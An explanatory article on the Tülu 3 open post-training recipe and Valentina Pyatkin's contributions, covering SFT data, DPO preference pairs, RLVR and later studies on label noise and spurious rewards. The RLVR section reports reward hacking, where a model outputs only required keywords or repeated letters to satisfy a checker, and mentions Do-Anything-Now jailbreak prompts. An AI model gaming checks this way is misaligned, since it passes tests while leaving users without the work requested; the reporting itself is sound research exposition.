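# Valentina Pyatkin and the Tülu 3 Open Post-Training Report

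## What is Tülu 3, and what did Valentina Pyatkin contribute to it?

Tülu 3 is a family of open language models that comes with the data, code and instructions for making it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it with the University of Washington in November 2024. The team started from the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and trained them into assistants. Valentina Pyatkin, a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2 and the University of Washington, was one of the project's seven core contributors.

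A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may well answer, but it may also add more questions, because lists of questions are common in the documents it learned from. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. In 2024 the strongest post-training methods belonged to companies that disclosed little about them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3* that on 20 November of that year, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers, had released its post-training data. They set out to match the closed methods and to make their own work "fully open", which roughly means publishing the data and code along with the models.

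### The four stages

The recipe begins with prompts. The team picked the skills it wanted the models to have (knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety), chose benchmarks for each, and gathered prompts that exercise those skills. It split the benchmarks into a development suite, which guided design choices, and an unseen suite, which has no safety benchmark and whose scores the team did not look at while developing the models.

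Supervised finetuning (SFT) comes next. The model sees prompts paired with example responses and learns to imitate the responses.

In the third stage the team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. DPO shifts the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Older methods first train a separate reward model to score responses, but DPO uses the pairs directly. Some of the responses came from the Tülu model after SFT, and some from other language models.

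The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name the team coined. The model answers a maths problem, for example, and a program compares its answer with the known one. The model gets a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. This works only where a program can check the answer, so the team used it for mathematics and for instructions such as to write a required number of paragraphs.

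Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. The first models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The team later applied nearly the same recipe to a 405-billion-parameter model, which took 256 GPUs running in parallel and left little money for tuning the settings. On the development suite, DPO raised the 8B model's average by about four points over SFT, and RLVR added less than half a point more. RLVR did not change the 70B model's average. Most of the measured gain after SFT came from DPO, the preference-tuning stage, though an average understates the effect of a stage that targets only a few skills.

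### Supervised finetuning in detail

The SFT mix contains 939,344 prompts, of which 36 percent are for mathematics, 15 percent for coding, and only 3 percent for precise instruction following.

About 70 percent of the prompts come from existing datasets. The team took 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4 from WildChat, 100,000 prompts from the multilingual Aya dataset, and about 90,000 classical language-processing tasks from FLAN v2. Because many public datasets are built from other datasets, the team traced licences by hand. It left out ShareGPT, a popular set of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them had never agreed to their use in training.

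The remaining 30 percent is synthetic. Language models tend to produce repetitive exercises when they write thousands of them, so the team used a method from earlier work and gave the generating model a different persona each time, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. It drew on about 250,000 personas. For mathematics and coding, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a problem to suit the persona. For instruction following, the team first wrote 33 example instructions by hand, covering the 25 constraint types in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. GPT-4o then produced similar ones, 29,980 in all.

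The Tülu 3 team kept good responses from humans or leading models and used GPT-4o to generate most of the missing ones (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs). Training on the persona sets and WildChat, which together make up two-fifths of the mix, therefore teaches the model to imitate closed commercial models.

To set the proportions of the training data, the team first trained a specialist model for each skill to estimate how high each score could go. It then combined the best specialist data mixes and kept adding, dropping and shrinking datasets to bring the general model's scores closer to the specialists'.

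Test questions often leak into public training data, and a model that has seen them will look better than it is. Removing this overlap is called decontamination. Lambert and colleagues compared training prompts with test questions using 8-grams, or runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A token in a test question counts as matched if it lies inside an 8-gram that also occurs in the training prompt. If more than half of a question's tokens match the same training prompt, the question overlaps with it. A dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2 percent of the questions in any benchmark.

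The team threw out every dataset that overlapped in this way with the unseen suite. If a dataset overlapped with the development suite, the team dropped it only if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed just the matching prompts. It removed 11.3 percent of NuminaMath-TIR, a set of maths problems. The cleaning lowered scores slightly. Leaked questions may have been raising them, but having less data could also explain the drop.

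Matching by wording catches a maths problem that differs from a test question only in its numbers, but it can miss a paraphrase. The team also tried matching by meaning, but could not reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. No such filter would fix the overlap with IFEval, because the synthetic instructions use its own list of constraints, so a prompt can be practice for the test without sharing an 8-gram with it.

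Training made two passes over the data, which took six hours on 32 GPUs for the 8B model and fifty hours on 64 GPUs for the 70B model. Early on, a problem with how the software averaged prediction errors lowered performance. Suppose two responses have n₁ and n₂ tokens and total prediction errors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Processing them together gives an average error of (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/(n₁ + n₂), in which every token counts equally. Processing them one after the other, as happens when memory is tight, gives (ℓ₁/n₁ + ℓ₂/n₂)/2, in which a ten-token response counts as much as a thousand-token one. The team switched to summing the errors, which restores equal weight per token.

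The 8B model averaged 60.1 after SFT on the new mix, compared with 48.3 for a Llama model of the same size trained on the previous Tülu mix. The team retrained the 8B model with a different part of the data left out each time to see which parts were responsible for the improvement.

| Training data | Average of 12 | IFEval | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | HumanEval+ (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Safety |
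|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 81.4 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 80.5 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 80.7 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

The largest drop anywhere was on IFEval, which fell from 72.8 to 53.6 without the persona data. That 19-point loss is enough to explain the drop in the twelve-benchmark average. The other eleven benchmarks were about level overall, though coding and MATH slipped a little. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K fell as well, but in their own figures it rose from 76.2 to 76.8. The evidence for the persona method is therefore strong for instruction following and rather weak elsewhere, and the strong evidence comes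 from a test whose constraint types the team had copied. Only a test with different constraints could show whether the skill was general, and the team later built one, IFEval-OOD.

Training without the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and changed no other benchmark score by as much as two points. The team calls safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that a developer can add it without much loss in other skills. The team also found that contrastive prompts, like those in the CoCoNot dataset, helped stop the model from refusing harmless requests.

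The team trained the 8B model with five random seeds, and the averages ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1, so the drops of one to two points in the first column are probably not due to chance. Single benchmarks are likely to vary more than an average of twelve, so I would not read anything into a one-point change in the other columns. At 70B, the averages from three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider spread than any of the drops in the 8B average, and the team kept the best run.

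### Pyatkin's part

SFT is the one training stage for which Pyatkin has no listed role. The report ends with a statement of contributions that sorts its 23 authors into groups, and her name appears in four of them:

- preference-tuned model development, with six others;
- reinforcement-learning model development, with four others;
- evaluation tooling, decontamination and the testing of rival models, with thirteen others;
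- mentorship and advising, with six others.

The first two of these groups include training and data curation. Among the seven core contributors, only she and Nathan Lambert, the report's first author, are also listed as mentors.

The statement does not divide the work more finely than that or assign any experiment to one person. Lambert and colleagues describe the names as alphabetical, which is true of most groups but not of reinforcement learning, where Pyatkin is fourth of five in no evident order. Neither ordering shows who did more. The groups also record only each author's "primary contributing role", so her absence from the SFT group does not prove that she did no work on it. On her homepage, Pyatkin marks all seven core contributors as equal and lists herself first, while the report lists her third.

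Some of Pyatkin's earlier work did reach the SFT data through CoCoNot, which supplied 10,983 prompts. CoCoNot comes from *The Art of Saying No* (2024), a study she co-authored on when a model should not comply with a request.

Three of her other projects relate more directly to the Tülu 3 stages where she has a listed role. She was third author of the Tülu 2 report (2023), whose recipe already used DPO on preference data labelled by AI, and second author of RewardBench (2024), a benchmark for reward models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which she co-authored, varied the components of preference learning one at a time. Better preference data made the largest difference, followed by the choice of algorithm, and then by a better reward model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model, did somewhat better than DPO. The Tülu 3 team nonetheless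 chose a version of DPO for its preference stage because it was simpler and took less compute to experiment with.

Pyatkin earned her doctorate in natural language processing at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and her early papers deal with discourse and the meanings a text leaves implicit. She says she now aims to find "optimal recipes" for post-training, from generating preference data to developing reinforcement-learning algorithms. She is a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2 and the University of Washington, according to a notice on nomad.watch for a talk in Zurich. She is also a part-time affiliate of the ETH AI Center in Zurich, and in that role she mentors students and works on post-training for the Swiss AI Initiative.

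Pyatkin (2025) connects the linguistics with the engineering in *Training Precise Language Models for Imprecise Humans*, a talk she gave at the University of California, Irvine, in February 2025. She describes a spectrum of how fully a task is specified. Preference modelling is at the underspecified end, where two people can disagree about which of two answers is better because nobody has told them what "better" means. Instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, are at the other end. The third and fourth stages of Tülu 3 are close to these two ends, respectively.

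Pyatkin criticizes the standard way of handling underspecified requests. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the chance that people will prefer one response to the other. In another talk, *From Instructions to Interaction*, she argues that such models often choose decisively even when human annotators are split. At Irvine she proposed alternatives that can represent several preferences at once, and a way to train models to ask for missing context. DPO has no separate reward model, but it also learns from pairs in which a person or a model has already marked one response as better.

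## How was the preference data made, and which choices mattered?

For Tülu 3, GPT-4o did nearly all of that marking. Lambert and colleagues adapted the procedure from UltraFeedback, an earlier public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers of many models.

### From a prompt to a pair

The team reused prompts from the SFT mix and added unused prompts from the same sources. It also took prompts from UltraFeedback and added checkable constraints to ordinary requests. For each prompt, it randomly chose four models from a pool of 22, which ranged from a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model to GPT-4o. For some prompts, one response in the pair came from the Tülu SFT model and the other from a model in the pool. The team calls these pairs on-policy, although only the Tülu response is.

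GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, using a written guideline for each. The team averaged the four ratings and labeled the response with the highest average "chosen". They picked the "rejected" response at random from those with lower averages. GPT-4o was also one of the models that wrote the responses, so it rated some of its own.

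Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants exactly two paragraphs. The ratings here are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and full, four paragraphs | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B: accurate but thin, two paragraphs | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C: vague, two paragraphs | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D: wrong, one paragraph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |

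A is the chosen response, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected one. Pairing A with D trains the model to be accurate, but pairing A with B trains it to ignore the paragraph limit. DPO uses only the two texts and their order, so it treats a gap of 0.25 the same as a gap of 2.75.

Pairs like A and B were probably common. The team made more than 66,000 pairs for prompts with added constraints and used programs to check whether the chosen responses met those constraints. Only about 26,000 passed, so in roughly three pairs out of five, the response that GPT-4o rated highest broke a constraint. In some cases, all four responses may have. Adding only the pairs that passed raised IFEval by one point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team put unfiltered pairs in the final mix.

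Tülu 3 made one set of preference pairs differently from the rest, without needing a judge to pick the better response. GPT-4o rewrote each persona instruction from the SFT data to drop one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response. The chosen response is better because it keeps the constraint that the rejected one breaks.

### What DPO does with a pair

Let π(c) and π(r) be the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and π₀(c) and π₀(r) the probabilities under the SFT model it started from. DPO maximises the average over all pairs of

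log σ( β·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β·log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in brackets, called the margin, into a probability that the chosen response is the better one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β times the log-ratio as each response's score. In DPO, the language model therefore also acts as the reward model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point during training, because a smaller change in the probabilities then produces the same margin.

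The team used a length-normalised version, which divides each term by the number of tokens in the response, |c| or |r|:

log σ( (β/|c|)·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − (β/|r|)·log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the probability is 0.5. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens later has a log-ratio of +20 and a rejected one of 100 tokens has −10. With β = 5, the value the team chose, the chosen response contributes 5 × 20/200 = 0.5 and the rejected one 5 × (−10)/100 = −0.5. The margin is 1.0, so the probability is σ(1.0), or about 0.73. The pair's effect on the model is proportional to one minus this probability. That factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the model already orders correctly change it less.

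Plain DPO with β = 0.1 would give the same pair a margin of 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. Both responses have moved by 0.1 per token, but the chosen one would contribute twice as much to the margin only because it is twice as long. People and LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and length normalisation is meant to keep the model from learning that preference.

The team compared algorithms by training an early SFT model, which averaged 55.7, on UltraFeedback. Length-normalised DPO reached 57.3, and no other method beat the starting score. Plain DPO got 55.2, PPO at best 55.5, and SimPO, a variant without the reference model π₀, at best 52.9. But the team reports six settings for length-normalised DPO, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one for plain DPO. The plain DPO run made three passes over the data, while the best length-normalised run made one. With the same β and learning rate, length-normalised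 DPO scored 53.4 after three passes. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the settings matter than that one algorithm is better than another. At 70B, changing only the learning rate raised the score with the final data mix from 71.1 to 74.4.

PPO had slightly outperformed DPO in Pyatkin's earlier comparison. The Tülu 3 team tried PPO later in development, using the same prompts as DPO and a reward model trained once and never tuned. PPO scored slightly below DPO. It took about 28 hours on two eight-GPU machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much GPU time, not counting the reward model. Lambert and colleagues say that more tuning might have raised PPO's score. Even so, the difference in GPU time is large enough to justify choosing DPO.

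### Which data choices helped

Training on more unique prompts improved the models, but adding more response pairs for the same prompts did not. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and the team paired them in new ways to expand the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs. The average score barely changed, and scores on a few benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell.

Prompts not used in SFT gave slightly better results than 100,000 prompts reused from it. For WildChat, however, reused prompts alone gave a better average than reused and unused prompts together. Including on-policy pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses, but only 7 percent of the final 8B mix is labeled on-policy.

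The choice of judge hardly mattered. Five judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the models trained on their labels had average scores ranging from 56.6 (with Llama 3.1 70B as judge) to 57.3 (with GPT-4o). Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, reached 57.2. The team picked GPT-4o because it was convenient, fast and cheap.

Persona pairs for instruction following raised IFEval scores, but those for mathematics and coding did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score. The team also kept the prompts of three existing preference datasets and regenerated the responses and labels with its own pipeline, which gave better models than the original data. This suggests that the pipeline as a whole helped, but because both the responses and the labels changed, it is unclear from this comparison which of them made the difference.

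The final mixes were as follows.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, on-policy | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, off-policy | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| Prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts containing constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| WildChat, reused from SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat, unused in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
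| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Persona instruction following | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

Over a third of the 8B model's preference pairs target precise instruction following, compared with 3 percent of the SFT prompts. In the mixing experiments, the mix used for the 8B model averaged 61.99, slightly below the 62.27 of the best mix without persona pairs. The team accepted the lower average for a better IFEval score. Thirteen of the mixes it tried averaged between 60.8 and 62.3, so no single ingredient changed the average much.

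The average scores on the development suite after each stage were as follows.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

(The 8B model's SFT average is half a point higher here than in the SFT experiments, mainly because the team changed how it prompted MMLU, a test of general knowledge.)

Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares the answers of two systems. Scores on it rose from 12.4 to 33.5 at 8B and from 26.3 to 49.6 at 70B, which accounts for 1.8 of the 4.1 points gained at 8B and more than half of the 3.6 gained at 70B. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences could be expected to score well with a closely related judge. The math gains are harder to dismiss because the correct answers don't depend on a judge's preferences. At 8B, MATH rose from 31.5 to 42.0 and GSM8K from 76.2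 to 84.3. Coding scores fell by two to three points.

### Did the responses have to be good?

Training on the final mix beat training on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suspect the difference was larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the model being trained.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of the chosen response. They started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model and kept the same prompts, but replaced all the responses. Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as the Tülu model, generated every chosen response, and the 1.5B version generated every rejected one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's response was better. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks.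 Training it on the original Tülu 3 pairs raised the average to 63.0, and training it on the Qwen pairs instead raised it to 63.4.

A toy experiment shows how this can work. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Finetuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to add headings and kept adding them until almost every word was one. DPO on pairs where both answers had three headings changed almost nothing. This effect is also a risk, because DPO will amplify unwanted differences between chosen and rejected responses too.

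Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Let α measure how well a model's parameters line up with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. A student with alignment α₀ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher (α_c) to those of a worse teacher (α_r). The useful part of the training signal is

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²)

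With invented values of 0.3 and 0.2 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student, this is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, which is positive even though both teachers are much worse than the student. The teachers' errors can outweigh it, but in high dimensions they seldom align with the student's errors. Most pairs of teachers therefore help, provided training stops in time.

They measured the gap in real data by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o rate the responses. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data lie on the flat part of the same curve, which may be why the choice of judge and the exact mix made so little difference. The curve also suggests that drawing the rejected response at random was sensible, because always taking the runner-up would have produced smaller gaps.

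The quality of the chosen response still matters up to a point. Training on pairs that preferred a 1.5B model's response to a 0.5B model's gave a gain of only 2.1 points, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the chosen response should not be much worse than what the model being trained can already write. That fits the suspicion about UltraFeedback at 70B. A quality gap between the two responses is not always enough, since pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made the Tülu model worse.

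Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labelling for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. In their own pairs, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response 80.5 percent of the time, and relabelling with GPT-4o instead of always choosing the larger model's response did not raise the average score. For an 8B model and these benchmarks, responses from strong models and a GPT-4o judge were therefore probably unnecessary. The recipe still depends on strong models, however, because the SFT model had already learned from GPT-4o's answers. Geng and colleagues also kept the Tülu 3 team's prompts, so their result does not show that collecting those prompts was unnecessary.

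### How reliable are the labels?

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets by training eight models on each with fixed settings. The Tülu 3 mix gave all eight models their best average score. It raised the average of a Llama 8B model already trained on Tülu's SFT data from 50.1 to 54.0, compared with 52.1 for the next-best dataset. But the Tülu 3 mix is more than four times the size of each of the others, so its lead could come from careful selection, quantity, or both.

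They then scored every response with a separate reward model. It gave the rejected response the higher score in 20 to 30 percent of the Tülu 3 pairs, and the rate was similar in three of the other datasets. The reward model makes mistakes too, so not all of these pairs are mislabelled, but when two automatic judges disagree this often, many of the labels must be close calls or errors.

Djuhera and colleagues used the scores to build UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets that is 30 percent smaller than the Tülu 3 mix. The same Llama model averaged 56.0 when trained on UltraMix and 54.0 when trained on the Tülu 3 mix. Their first attempt kept only well-written prompts and pairs whose order matched the reward model's scores. It averaged 54.2, with lower scores than the Tülu 3 mix on IFEval, MATH and coding. Most of the improvement came after they put back maths, coding and information-seeking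 examples, which restored the balance of skills.

One of their tests seems to contradict delta learning. On HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, keeping only the pairs with large reward gaps lowered the Llama model's average by 1.1 points, while keeping every pair in the confirmed order raised it by 0.7. But the large-gap filter removed 60 percent of the data, and the loss of prompts could explain the drop. Geng and colleagues varied the gap with the prompts held fixed, which is a cleaner test of the gap's effect, but the HelpSteer3 result is more useful for someone pruning an existing dataset.

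A reward model can only help find labels that look wrong, but sometimes there is no right label because people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, with Pyatkin as last author, examined the individual votes in two datasets labelled by people. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand and traced over 75 percent to matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

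LLM judges do not detect disagreement among annotators well. On MultiPref, a GPT-style judging prompt produced a winner in 73.8 percent of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1 percent of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it produced a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3 percent) than when they agreed (64.6 percent). When annotators split over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance in 68 percent of cases and refusal in 18 percent.

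Zhang and colleagues did not test Tülu 3's rating procedure, but it leaves less room for disagreement than the datasets they studied. GPT-4o gave all four ratings that the team averaged, so the average doesn't reflect the views of different people, and it hides any conflict between, say, helpfulness and instruction following. Labelling responses as chosen or rejected then discards the size of the gap between their averages. This loses little for a maths problem, but for the necklace question, DPO pushes the model towards one length of answer for everybody.

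As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts the spread of opinion about each response as well as the average. On MultiPref it picked the preferred response about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4 against 66.3 percent). It was better at recognising disputed pairs, scoring 0.615 against the ordinary model's 0.458, where guessing would score 0.5. This is a modest success, and the method needs several people's votes on each pair, which the Tülu 3 pipeline never collected.

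## How did training on checkable rewards work, and did the skills generalise?

RLVR, the last stage of Tülu 3, avoids disputed labels by using only prompts whose responses a program can check.

### From a response to a reward

The model that comes out of DPO writes a response y to a prompt x, and a program checks it. Lambert and colleagues set the reward v(x, y) at 10 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. Training then maximises the average, over responses the model writes itself, of

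v(x, y) − β·KL[π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the DPO model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. For a single response, log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] estimates the divergence.

Suppose the prompt asks how much a baker has left after selling 12 loaves at $3 each and spending $10 on flour. One response ends in 26. The program extracts the final number, which matches the stored answer, and returns a reward of 10. If the log-ratio for this response is 8, then with β = 0.05 (the value for the final 8B model) the penalty is 0.4 and the total is 9.6. A second response with the same log-ratio ends in 46, so its reward is 0 and its total is −0.4. The program checks only the final number, so a response that reached 26 by bad reasoning would also get the full 10.

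PPO compares each total with a forecast from a second network, the value model. If the forecast here is 7, the first response scored 2.6 above it and the second 7.4 below, so PPO makes the first response's tokens more likely and the second's less likely. To keep each update small, PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than 20 percent away from its value when the model wrote the response. The model then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. The value model worked best when the team built it from a reward model, so preference data still had a small part in this stage.

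The team trained on 29,946 prompts, of which 7,473 came from the GSM8K training set and 7,500 from the MATH training set. The other 14,973 were ordinary instructions from the Tülu 2 data with constraints from IFEval's list added. The maths prompts also included worked examples in the same style as the tests. The RLVR prompts therefore closely resembled those in three development benchmarks, though they did not include the test questions.

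### What it gained

| Benchmark | 8B after DPO | 8B after RLVR | 70B after DPO | 70B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The 8B model improved on all three target benchmarks. The team chose the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which slightly inflates those two gains. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval but did worse on other benchmarks.

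Training changed the 70B model little. Its KL divergence stayed below 1 throughout, probably because the team used a low learning rate after a higher one had increased the divergence and lowered scores. Its GSM8K score also had little room to improve. The 405B model is better evidence of what the method can do at scale. The team trained it only on MATH problems, and its MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 updates and was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

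RLVR used a lot of compute for what it added at 8B. The run took 65 hours, compared with 10 hours for DPO, both on eight GPUs. However, the team kept a checkpoint from before the end of the RLVR run.

The safety drop at 8B comes mostly from Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts that wrap harmful requests in instructions meant to switch off refusals. The model handled 88.3 percent of them correctly after SFT, 69.7 percent after DPO and 62.0 percent after RLVR. The final score is still well above the 45.0 percent of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant built on the same base model. RLVR included no safety prompts, so only the KL penalty kept the model close to its earlier training.

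### Passing the check without doing the task

Lambert and colleagues trained with several values of β to test how far the model could drift from its starting point without harm. A lower β allowed more drift, and the average score usually fell, though in one set of runs the model that drifted furthest had the best average. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's reward on GSM8K. This made the averages noisier and gave lower GSM8K scores than the program's reward alone.

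The report's appendix gives examples of too much drift. One training prompt asks for the length of a pen in centimetres and requires the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly". With β = 0.01, the model answered with only those two words. When a prompt required the letter e 14 times, it wrote the letter 14 times, separated by commas. Both responses receive the full reward from the program but are useless.

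With β = 0.1, the model did try to answer. For the second prompt, it gave a typical pen length and added that the letter e appeared 14 times, when it appeared 15 times. This response was far more useful but earned no reward. The problem arises partly because randomly pairing tasks with constraints produces requests that nobody would make, but it can also happen with a sensible request when the program checks only part of what the user wants.

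### How new was it?

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had rewarded models for correct answers. In STaR (2022), a model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers finetuned it on the attempts that reached the known answer. VinePPO (2024) used right-or-wrong rewards from GSM8K and MATH with a modified form of PPO. The Tülu 3 team contributed the name, extended the approach to instruction following, and made it part of a recipe for a general assistant.

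The approach spread widely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with the same kind of rule-based reward. Many later projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits RLVR with a "central role" in the recent progress of language models and the rise of AI agents.

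### Do the rewards have to be right?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, found that a model's maths score could rise even when the rewards were wrong or random. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

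Shao and colleagues attribute the maths gains from random rewards to clipping. The 20 percent limit is relative, so a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches it at 0.06, while a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities regardless of correctness, but the limit restricts rare tokens more, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in Python-like code, without running it, and this habit helps. Before training, 60.9 percent of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

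Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest another explanation, which is that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen did this in none of the cases. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

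Part of the improvement may also come from a poor starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen was less accurate when prompted in its chat format, which it had not learned before RLVR, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticise the baselines in several RLVR papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting.

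The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists a third explanation, that random rewards help strong models in general, and cites gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* adds that a model's stage of training matters. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Random rewards produced high accuracy only in some runs that started from much later checkpoints. This fits the view that random rewards can bring out a skill the model nearly has, but it doesn't establish how they do so.

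The finding matters less for Tülu 3, which builds on Llama 3.1. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, Llama models gained little or nothing from spurious rewards. Even Qwen gained far less from them on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after Qwen's training data ended, where the changes ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. The RLVR gains in Tülu 3 are therefore probably due to the correct rewards, although the team did not run a random-reward control to test this.

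### The unseen suite

Tülu 3 looks weaker when judged on whether its skills carry over to other tests. The team had set aside seven benchmarks: GPQA and MMLU-Pro for knowledge, AGIEval for reasoning, DeepMind Mathematics, BigCodeBench for coding, and two new tests of instruction following, IFEval-OOD and HREF. Team members designed the prompts separately from those of the development suite and made them more like real requests, with clear instructions instead of a series of worked examples.

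For IFEval-OOD, the team collected 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, some from other researchers and some of its own. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The team attached most of the constraints to real user prompts from WildChat that were not in the training data, and human annotators removed pairings that made no sense, such as requiring 23 names in a paraphrase of a sentence that has none. The last group consists of handwritten tasks, such as producing a data table in a set format.

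| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2 | 27.8 |
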